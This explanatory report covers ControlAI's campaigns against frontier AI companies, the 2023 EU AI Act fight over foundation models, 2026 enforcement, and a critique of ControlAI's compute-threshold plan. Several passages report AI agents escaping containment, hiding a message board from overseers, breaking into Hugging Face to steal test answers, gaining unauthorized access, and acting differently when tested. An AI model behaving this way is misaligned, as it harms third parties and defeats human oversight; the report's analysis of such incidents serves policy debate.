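# ControlAI's campaigns against frontier AI companies and Big Tech lobbying

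## ControlAI and its case against the AI companies

ControlAI is a non-profit organization that campaigns for laws to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti founded it in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and remains its chief executive. Miotti previously worked on AI policy at Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, describes ControlAI as an offshoot of Conjecture. ControlAI's staff draft bills, brief legislators and produce advertisements and videos in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany. They treat the leading AI companies as opponents whom the law must restrain, while many other AI safety organizations advise those companies or test their models.

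According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the group is a company limited by guarantee in Britain, a form without shareholders, and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" group, which may lobby without a cap and need not publish its donors' names. Longterm Wiki lists no major funder that ControlAI has disclosed, although the group faults others for secrecy. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its current strategy, wrote in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that it began with short campaigns to bring in money, and later raised enough for a long one on superintelligence. In April 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimated in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that a "concrete chance" at an international ban would cost about $50 million a year. The version on the forum LessWrong put that chance at 10%. A reader there, commenting on *$50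 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, pointed to a footnote that attributed the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling".

Connor Leahy is the group's other well-known voice. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that released some of the earliest open large language models, and then Conjecture, which he ran until 2026. He advised ControlAI before becoming its US director in 2026. Miotti has said that Leahy leads the American work from Washington.

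The term superintelligence, or ASI, recurs throughout ControlAI's campaigns. It means AI far more capable than humans across most tasks, though ControlAI usually sets the bar higher. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which outlines the group's current strategy, describes it as "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined", while the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, describes it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The first description is about intelligence and the second is about power, and a legislature that wanted a ban would need a criterion that inspectors could measure before such a system existed.

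A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build many applications; the final EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. A compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger based on the number of calculations used to train a model. It appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate that number in advance, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Self-regulation means safety rules that companies write and enforce for themselves, including voluntary commitments and codes. Binding regulation means rules set in law, with an enforcer and penalties.

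### From the companies' warnings to a ban

ControlAI's argument starts with what the companies' own leaders have said. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Alfour shares the statement with lawmakers more than any other evidence, though he concedes that it is getting old and that the people involved have been less explicit since.

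The group has sometimes stretched this premise. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI's account of its 2023 work, says the major labs themselves admit that advanced AI "has a 10-25% chance of wiping out humanity", but gives no source. The range matches one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in a podcast interview in October 2023. Amodei was estimating the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, which includes disasters short of extinction. ControlAI presented his personal estimate as an admission by the major labs about extinction.

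ControlAI next argues that the same companies are racing to build superintelligence anyway. The companies are open about this aim and have given reasons for it. In 2023 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote that such systems would have "power beyond any technology yet created", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They wanted the public to set the limits democratically, but they defended going ahead because the technology could make the world much better and trying to stop it would also be risky and difficult. ControlAI rejects that last claim, and its whole program depends on the claim being wrong.

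ControlAI also argues that good intentions at any single company count for little, because a lab that slows down to be careful loses ground to one that does not. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that competitive pressure keeps companies from adopting even basic, long-known safety practices, so those practices have to be enforced. It cites tentative estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if things go on roughly as today, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, but the lower risk under an enforced agreement supports ControlAI's case.

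ControlAI therefore concludes that only law can stop the race. The premise about competition would equally support licensing or mandatory safety standards, so the group's case for a ban depends on a further premise, stated on its home page: "No method exists to contain or control such a system." Someone who expects researchers to find a method in time can accept the rest of the argument and still prefer regulation that lets development continue.

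The group's language about the companies is harsh. Its 2023 campaign page called their safety policies "ostensibly cautious". It wrote in later strategy documents that a lab that receives a bad test result remains free to carry on and "kill everyone". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published by TIME on 23 September, Miotti (2026) wrote that "governments need to act now to prohibit superintelligence" and that they should not wait for another warning shot.

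Miotti also accuses the industry of buying its way out of regulation. In forum comments, he cites nearly $130 million in fees to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, and a super PAC (a US political fund that may raise and spend without limit) that had raised more than $125 million to use against candidates who favor AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, support the core of the super PAC claim. They report that the fund, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 to discourage regulation, with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Brockman. By October 2026 it was struggling. It had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and funds that back AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections.

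Miotti was less careful about Anthropic, whose political donations he listed as another example of the same lobbying. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. ControlAI may think that regulation is far too weak, but the donation went to opponents of the lobbying Miotti was criticizing.

### The case against self-regulation

ControlAI's first campaign, in the autumn of 2023, was against AI companies' policies on scaling, which means building ever larger models with ever more computing power. Under a Responsible Scaling Policy, a format that Anthropic introduced that September, a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and promises to have certain safeguards ready before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. ControlAI objected that such policies would let labs scale "without limits or guardrails". Taken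 literally, this is wrong, because the policies consist of conditions on scaling. A better form of the objection is that the company itself sets the danger levels, decides whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite the policy when it becomes inconvenient.

In *Taking control*, a policy paper published the day before the summit opened, Miotti (2023) argued that voluntary commitments were an inadequate response to extinction risk. The paper proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that before running a critical experiment, a company would have to present affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction stayed below an acceptable level. ControlAI supported this case with publicity in London and a YouGov poll. According to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), 74% of respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% supported a global ban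 on AI smarter than humans.

ControlAI claims to have "reversed" an endorsement of scaling policies at the summit, and says that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term even when asked. The summit's declaration did leave out scaling policies, but ControlAI's only evidence that it caused the omission is the sequence of events. But the British government had published guidance recommending "responsible capability scaling" days before the summit, and at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Within weeks of Bletchley, the European Union's talks on its AI Act led to a parallel fight over self-regulation.

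In 2026 ControlAI drew attention to one such framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which grades the company's models for dangerous abilities, with "critical" as the top grade. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. About a week later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the Preparedness team, which did the grading. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) connected the announcement with the report and added that OpenAI's own framework required it to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities.

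OpenAI flatly denied disbanding the team. The newspaper's sources said the company had moved senior researchers to other teams, so both sides may have been describing the same reshuffle. Bilge and Miotti do report the denial, but they summarize the framework less precisely. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition. That summer the company voluntarily slowed some of its work for as long as it thought it should. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened security, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. In November it announced an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

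Bilge and Miotti have stronger evidence in an older case. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than humans, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that it never kept the promise. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. Altman and Brockman replied that they took their role very seriously and that "there's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI", in a statement reprinted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas.) Their reply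 did not defend the broken pledge, and no outside body could make OpenAI keep it.

ControlAI's most vivid evidence came from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI revealed that an autonomous agent being tested had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, adds that the agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realized, and that Hugging Face had by then gone to the FBI. OpenAI called it "a new kind of security incident" and said it expected such events to become more common. Bilge and Miotti, who drew partly on a talk by two OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, describe a swarm of agents rather than a single one. They say the agents had built a hidden message board inside OpenAI that went unnoticed for months, and that they broke into Hugging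 Face to get the answers to a test.

They conclude that although labs commonly promise to test a model and withhold it if it proves dangerous, the test can itself do the damage, because the tester has to run the model and give it a computer. Many of the agents in the swarm were still being trained rather than tested, and rules about release do not cover training. The second conclusion is that testing can show that a model has some ability or goal but cannot show that it lacks one. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

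The argument about the timing of rules is strong, and it would count against any law, binding or not, that applied only at release. The incident does not fully support Bilge and Miotti's broader claim that the companies "cannot control their AIs." The agents were cheating on an exam, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and the damage was limited. Still, the incident was a serious failure of containment and monitoring at OpenAI, a leading lab, and it is some evidence of how OpenAI would handle a far more capable system. How strong that evidence is depends on whether OpenAI's security improves faster than its models do.

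Despite this, governments have not given up on self-regulation. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that the US administration's plan might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. By contrast, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, says in an endorsement on ControlAI's home page that the risks "cannot be left to voluntary commitments from corporations".

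### Opposing the labs or working with them

ControlAI also criticizes people who share its fears. *Designing the DIP*, which explains the strategy ControlAI launched in March 2025, dismisses other plans as partial and says they proceed "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". Its example is METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR develops and improves its tests and may one day catch a model doing something alarming and tell a company or a government, but nothing would then oblige anyone to act.

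The group accuses insiders of secrecy, saying they discuss extinction among themselves but play it down in public. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, the researcher Paul Christiano and others, which does not mention extinction. However, the paper's introduction acknowledges the worry about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, then argues that accidents can be discussed productively, and more precisely, without such extreme scenarios. The paper made this choice of emphasis openly, though, as ControlAI would say, the choice also helped keep the subject away from legislators.

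ControlAI accuses Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field (since renamed Coefficient Giving), of being undemocratic. It describes a plan to put "responsible" people in charge of building superintelligence. ControlAI correctly notes that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and his brother-in-law, Dario Amodei, is CEO. ControlAI also says that the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, helped to found Anthropic. That cannot be true, because Anthropic started in 2021 and the fund in February 2022. FTX's money reached Anthropic later, as an investment. This error doesn't undermine ControlAI's main complaint that a small, closely connected circle made large decisions about a dangerous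 technology without asking anybody else.

Alfour went further in February 2026, describing a "spectre" that offers worried people respectable alternatives to telling lawmakers the truth. Investors can fund Anthropic, engineers can join a lab's safety department or a testing organization, and policy experts can work at think tanks that almost never mention extinction. Readers on LessWrong replied that he had not shown that his own method works better. One argued that "the jury is still out" on whether calling for an immediate moratorium works better than strengthening Britain's AI Security Institute and improving tests. The same reader looked up a parliamentary speech by Ben Lake, a ControlAI supporter, and found that it relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, a testing organization of the kind Alfour disparages. Campaigners need evidence that models misbehave, and much of it comes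 from people who work with the companies.

Critics have also accused ControlAI itself of dishonesty. From December 2023 to June 2024 it ran a campaign against deepfakes, which are AI-made fake images and recordings of real people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it misled anyone and said its arguments were in an accompanying report. Miotti answered a similar accusation with a list of public statements about extinction going back to 2023, including his own article in TIME and Leahy's address at the House of Lords. The list shows that ControlAI did not hide its views, but it does not explain why a group that believed humanity's survival was at stake spent half a year on deepfakes. Alfour's remark about early campaigns and funding is probably the most honest explanation available.

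Those who favor cooperation can cite Anthropic's October 2026 announcement that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. This answers part of the complaint about secrecy. But ControlAI's objection to METR was about what happens after a bad finding, and the access gives METR no power to stop a training run.

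Company leaders have also begun asking for rules. Ahmed reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for "robust safeguards" and a regulatory regime led by the United States. When Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill in September 2025, it said it would prefer a federal law. The bill mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements are binding, but a company that meets them is still free to build superintelligence.

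*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a post of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI's Altman and Brockman propose that the labs agree on shared limits to how far AI may outstrip people. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

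Altman and Brockman's support for shared rules makes it hard to maintain ControlAI's picture of executives who refuse to consider limits. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. A wholly reckless company would not have done that. Yet Altman and Brockman say they want shared rules because cautious labs would otherwise fall behind, which is also ControlAI's premise about competition.

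The proposal contains almost nothing about enforcement. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. An agreement among companies without an inspector or a penalty is self-regulation, however strict its wording. The proposal also still assumes that the labs will continue toward superintelligence in stages. OpenAI's leaders had already asked for public oversight in 2023. Between that request and the proposal, Brockman helped finance the super PAC that set out to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

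## The 2023 campaign to keep foundation models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. Its draft banned a few applications, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and left most others alone. Models with no fixed purpose did not fit this scheme, and that became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems and left the hard questions to the Commission. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, when it adopted a draft whose new Article 28b required developers of foundation models to show regulators how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

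The three institutions then entered the trilogue, closed talks to settle the law's final text. By October negotiators were discussing a top tier of "very capable" models that independent auditors would check. On 7 November Spain, then chairing the Council, proposed giving the Commission sole power to investigate developers in this area and to demand access to their models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

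Within two weeks France, Germany and Italy had rejected this approach. According to press reports relayed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023), they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and, at least at first, face no penalties for breaking them. Strict rules would apply only to high-risk applications. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) gave the example that the law would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. A flaw in GPT-4 could spread to thousands of products, which regulators would have to pursue one at a time.

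Parliament refused. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wrote, "We cannot close our eyes to the risks." He had argued that spring against classing chatbots as high-risk by default.

### Who lobbied, and for what

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates business lobbying in Brussels, blamed the technology industry for the three governments' reversal. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, and the group's *Byte by byte* counted 185 with companies or trade associations. It also counted 97 meetings held by commissioners and their senior staff, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* puts the industry shares at 66% and 86%.

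These are counts of logged meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI. They do not show how long a meeting lasted, what anyone asked for or whether it changed a vote. "Industry" includes every kind of business, so a meeting with a small software firm that wanted tougher rules on OpenAI would add to the total.

The timing is a bigger problem for the group's argument. The Parliament data end on 12 October, and 225 of the 277 meetings took place before Parliament voted in June. The MEPs whom companies lobbied heavily that spring later defended the rules, although Corporate Europe Observatory notes that by June they had already dropped a stricter plan. The November reversal came from the French, German and Italian governments, and the figures include no meetings with national ministers.

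Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, put Cédric O in charge of its EU relations. O had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was close to President Macron. He also helped launch an open letter from 150 European companies against the draft rules. In Germany, the government was championing Aleph Alpha, a start-up backed by SAP and Bosch. Ministers in both countries wanted a national competitor to the American labs, so they had their own reasons to listen to these companies.

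The American companies wanted different things. Microsoft and OpenAI had both told EU officials to regulate applications rather than the technology itself. By mid-October, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, provided the Act left out weaker ones. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for the most capable models, comparing it to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of the Act's articles.

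Industry's stated objections were about cost and clarity. The open letter warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and of a widening productivity gap with the United States. O argued that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. A group of technology associations complained of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023). That complaint was reasonable, since the negotiators were still changing the definitions. The cost argument also has some force, because Mistral had about eighteen employees, and paperwork that would be a trivial burden for Google could have occupied several of them. But that is a reason to put lighter requirements on small developers, and the tiers already did so. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated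 that only about ten providers would fall into the top tier.

### What ControlAI argued and did

ControlAI was a few weeks old when the three governments made their proposal. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that an exemption would leave "the most powerful and dangerous AI unregulated" and would leave small businesses that build on foundation models "entirely liable" for harms those models caused. It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, the group's reasons for existing.

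The first argument is slightly exaggerated, because the three governments did want codes of conduct. But without penalties, the codes would have been close to the self-regulation that ControlAI had opposed at Bletchley Park.

The argument about small firms was politically shrewder, because it used the governments' own concern for European start-ups to argue against their position. A company selling a recruitment tool built on GPT-4 would have had to prove that the tool met the high-risk rules, while only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. The phrase "entirely liable" is an overstatement, because the AI Act sets duties and fines, while other laws decide who compensates a victim. Small firms shared the worry. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, had urged governments to regulate foundation models, according to an opinion article that Euronews (2023)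 published on 6 December.

The campaign's best-documented action is an opinion poll. YouGov interviewed adults in France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 21 and 28 November, and ControlAI published the results the next day, when the member states' ambassadors were due to discuss Spain's negotiating mandate. Euronews (2023) reported that more than two thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models and that over 80% wanted the companies creating AI models to be legally liable for damage. The sample sizes in ControlAI's *Poll Results* add up to 4,393; the 1,000 respondents mentioned in the Euronews article were roughly the number in each country. Few people in 2023 had a settled view on foundation models, so the answers probably depended a good deal on how YouGov worded the questions.

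ControlAI used the poll to attack its opponents by name. Its *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* called Mistral an "American-funded AI company" at the forefront of France's campaign. It also reported that more than two thirds of respondents in every country wanted governments to be able to disable dangerous AI systems, which is closer to the group's real concern. ControlAI also gave the press a quotation from an unnamed Parliament official, who called the three governments' move a "declaration of war" and compared it to a climate law that left out oil companies. On its campaign page, ControlAI says it "drove media and public attention" to the issue, but lists no advertisements, letters or meetings.

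### The December deal and ControlAI's share in it

Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023 that covered foundation models. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip the documentation unless their model belongs to a stricter tier for "systemic risk".

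The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 just over that threshold, which becomes a weaker guide to capability each year as training methods improve. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

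France, Germany and Italy still got part of what they wanted. Parliament's draft would have required developers of all foundation models to deal with their models' risks, whereas the Act requires this only for the top tier. The Act also kept a role for codes of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, but companies now have a legal duty and can be fined for breaching it.

ControlAI lists among its achievements that it "Defeated exemption for foundation models in the final EU AI Act". The chronology makes that hard to accept. Parliament wrote its rules for foundation models four months before ControlAI existed. Parliament also had to approve the Act, so the three governments could not impose an exemption on it. Voss had rejected their proposal before YouGov finished its interviews. By 27 November, two days before the poll came out, the Commission had drafted a compromise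 that, as Meyer reported, required developers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring.

Many others were also campaigning, some for much longer. In April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere published a brief, with 57 further signatories, against exempting the developers of general-purpose AI, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*. Don't Spy EU, a digital rights campaign, wrote on 24 November that self-regulation "must be stopped at all costs". On the day ControlAI released its poll, Amnesty International urged the three governments not to give in to the industry, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* made a similar appeal on the day of the last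 trilogue.

These groups cared mostly about discrimination, surveillance, copyright and corporate power. Corporate Europe Observatory even thought talk of existential risk suited Big Tech, because it distracted from harms AI was already causing. The rules would have had determined defenders even without people who feared superintelligence.

ControlAI can fairly say that it joined a successful effort to keep foundation models in the Act and, at a useful moment, provided polling from the three countries that mattered most. It names no government or negotiator who changed position as a result, and the exemption would very probably have failed without ControlAI's campaign.

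### The rules in late 2026

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities, and the lobbying resumed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

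Dawn reported in July 2025 that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the text. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive, while others found it too fast and too technical to follow. The Code came out in July 2025, about two months late. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. It also describes a letter in which 46 chief executives made a last attempt to "stop the clock".

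The companies' reactions suggest that the final Code still had some substance. Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed. Developers that accept the safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework covering dangers including cyberattacks and loss of human control. These frameworks resemble in form the scaling policies that ControlAI had fought in its first campaign, but a regulator can now demand to see them and act on what it finds.

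The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law therefore already binds model developers, while the strict rules for high-risk applications are still to come, which is roughly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023.

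Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market, although the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

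The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By late November it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on that summer's security incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission going beyond questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding rules still depend on what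 companies declare about themselves.

Checking those declarations would require staff. The AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 38 in its AI safety team, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The Act also may not cover the incidents. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment when they attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) say that it therefore does not cover testing. The Commission does have some power over unreleased models, because developers must notify it once they know that they are building one of the most advanced models. Microsoft had asked in September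 2023 for an exemption for models "not placed on the market", but Parliament's own draft already exempted research, so lobbying does not fully explain the exemption.

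## The policies ControlAI proposes, from A Narrow Path to a UK ban

ControlAI wants regulation to start when a company decides what to build, which is earlier than under the EU's AI Act. It set out how in *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan from October 2024. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of national laws to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that those laws survive rivalry between countries. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is a research program for "transformative" AI that is powerful enough to automate much human work but stays under human control.

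Miotti explained the reasoning in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. ControlAI expected superintelligence within three to 15 years. Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because it made the drafters ask whether every measure would really hold for that long. He also thought governments and scientists would need most of that time to build institutions and a theory of intelligence. The figure is a guess about how fast they work, and Miotti admitted that some people thought it too short.

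### What Phase 0 would prohibit

The first condition of Phase 0 is that no AI may improve other AIs, since a system that did so at machine speed could outgrow every other safeguard. A reader on LessWrong objected that such a rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule applied only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimization instead of writing it by hand, and so to "a very small subset of all AI activities". A reader then asked whether found systems included nearly all useful AI systems, among them ChatGPT. The definition exempts handwritten software but does cover most of what the AI industry now makes, including ChatGPT.

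Miotti said that GPT-4 should not "considerably" help to develop GPT-5, but that AI developers could use AI to transcribe their meetings and Nvidia could use it to design chips. He conceded that the leading labs already used their models to speed up their engineers' work, and he would leave such borderline cases to the courts.

Phase 0 would also ban AIs that can break out of their environment. Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a broken puzzle in a 2024 security test. The model gained control of the virtual machine around it, started a fresh environment and solved the puzzle there. OpenAI's agents went much further when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. ControlAI would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to remove the ability, contain it or withdraw the system.

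A third condition bans "unbounded" AIs, meaning systems whose developers cannot show in advance which dangerous things the systems will be unable to do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, passes easily because it outputs only those predictions. A general model might pass if its developer could prove it had learned no chemistry and so could not help with chemical weapons. In an interview, Miotti said he thought developers could bound general systems in principle, but that nobody had done it. Read strictly, the condition would have outlawed every leading chatbot of 2024, although Miotti also said in the interview that his plan would not stop other AI development.

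The last condition limits how generally intelligent AI systems may become, and ControlAI proposed to enforce it through licenses. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a 2025 briefing for British lawmakers, would require developers to get a training license for any model that takes more than 10^25 calculations to train, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A data center that could perform more than 10^17 calculations per second, roughly the speed of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, would need a compute license and would have to track its hardware and identify its customers. Companies building on a licensed model would need an application license, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

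*Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), written for a contest to find faults in the plan, calls the plan's definitions vague, its rules on capabilities technically unsound and its licensing unfair.

### Why a compute limit wears out

A data center just below the licensing line would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^25 calculations. Miotti compared this delay to the "breakout time" that nuclear inspectors estimate, which is how long a country would need to make a bomb if it started cheating. A long breakout time gives other governments a chance to notice and respond.

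Better algorithms shorten the time the unlicensed data center needs to train a model of a given capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, training an equally capable model after three years would take 216 (6 × 6 × 6) times fewer calculations. A limit of 10^25 calculations would then allow a model that originally required about 2 × 10^27. The data center, which at first needed three years to train a model at the limit, could produce an equally capable one in about five days.

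Phase 0 would probably slow this progress, because labs find better algorithms partly through large experiments and increasingly with AI's help. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the time the data center needs would fall from three years to under five months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 would already have missed these models. A threshold of 10^25 might still catch them, but the margin is less than a factor of ten, and sixfold annual progress would erase it in about 15 months. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it would slow the labs for a while.

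The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) had already recommended. *Keep the Future Human*, a plan similar to ControlAI's, explicitly lets its international agency do this. ControlAI's 2025 briefing lets an AI Security Board set the thresholds, so the board could presumably lower them, but there is no schedule or formula for doing so. The group's own figure has risen. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide moratorium above a compute threshold, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, gives as 10^24. The briefing's threshold is higher but triggers a licensing requirement instead of a ban, so the change is not simply a retreat.

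Lowering the threshold would work for only a few years. To offset sixfold annual progress, the board would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 to about 5 × 10^22 after three years. After ten years it would be below 2 × 10^17, which the small, unlicensed data center could reach in two seconds. Long before then, inspectors would have to watch university clusters and eventually home computers. One LessWrong reader considered this the plan's main weakness.

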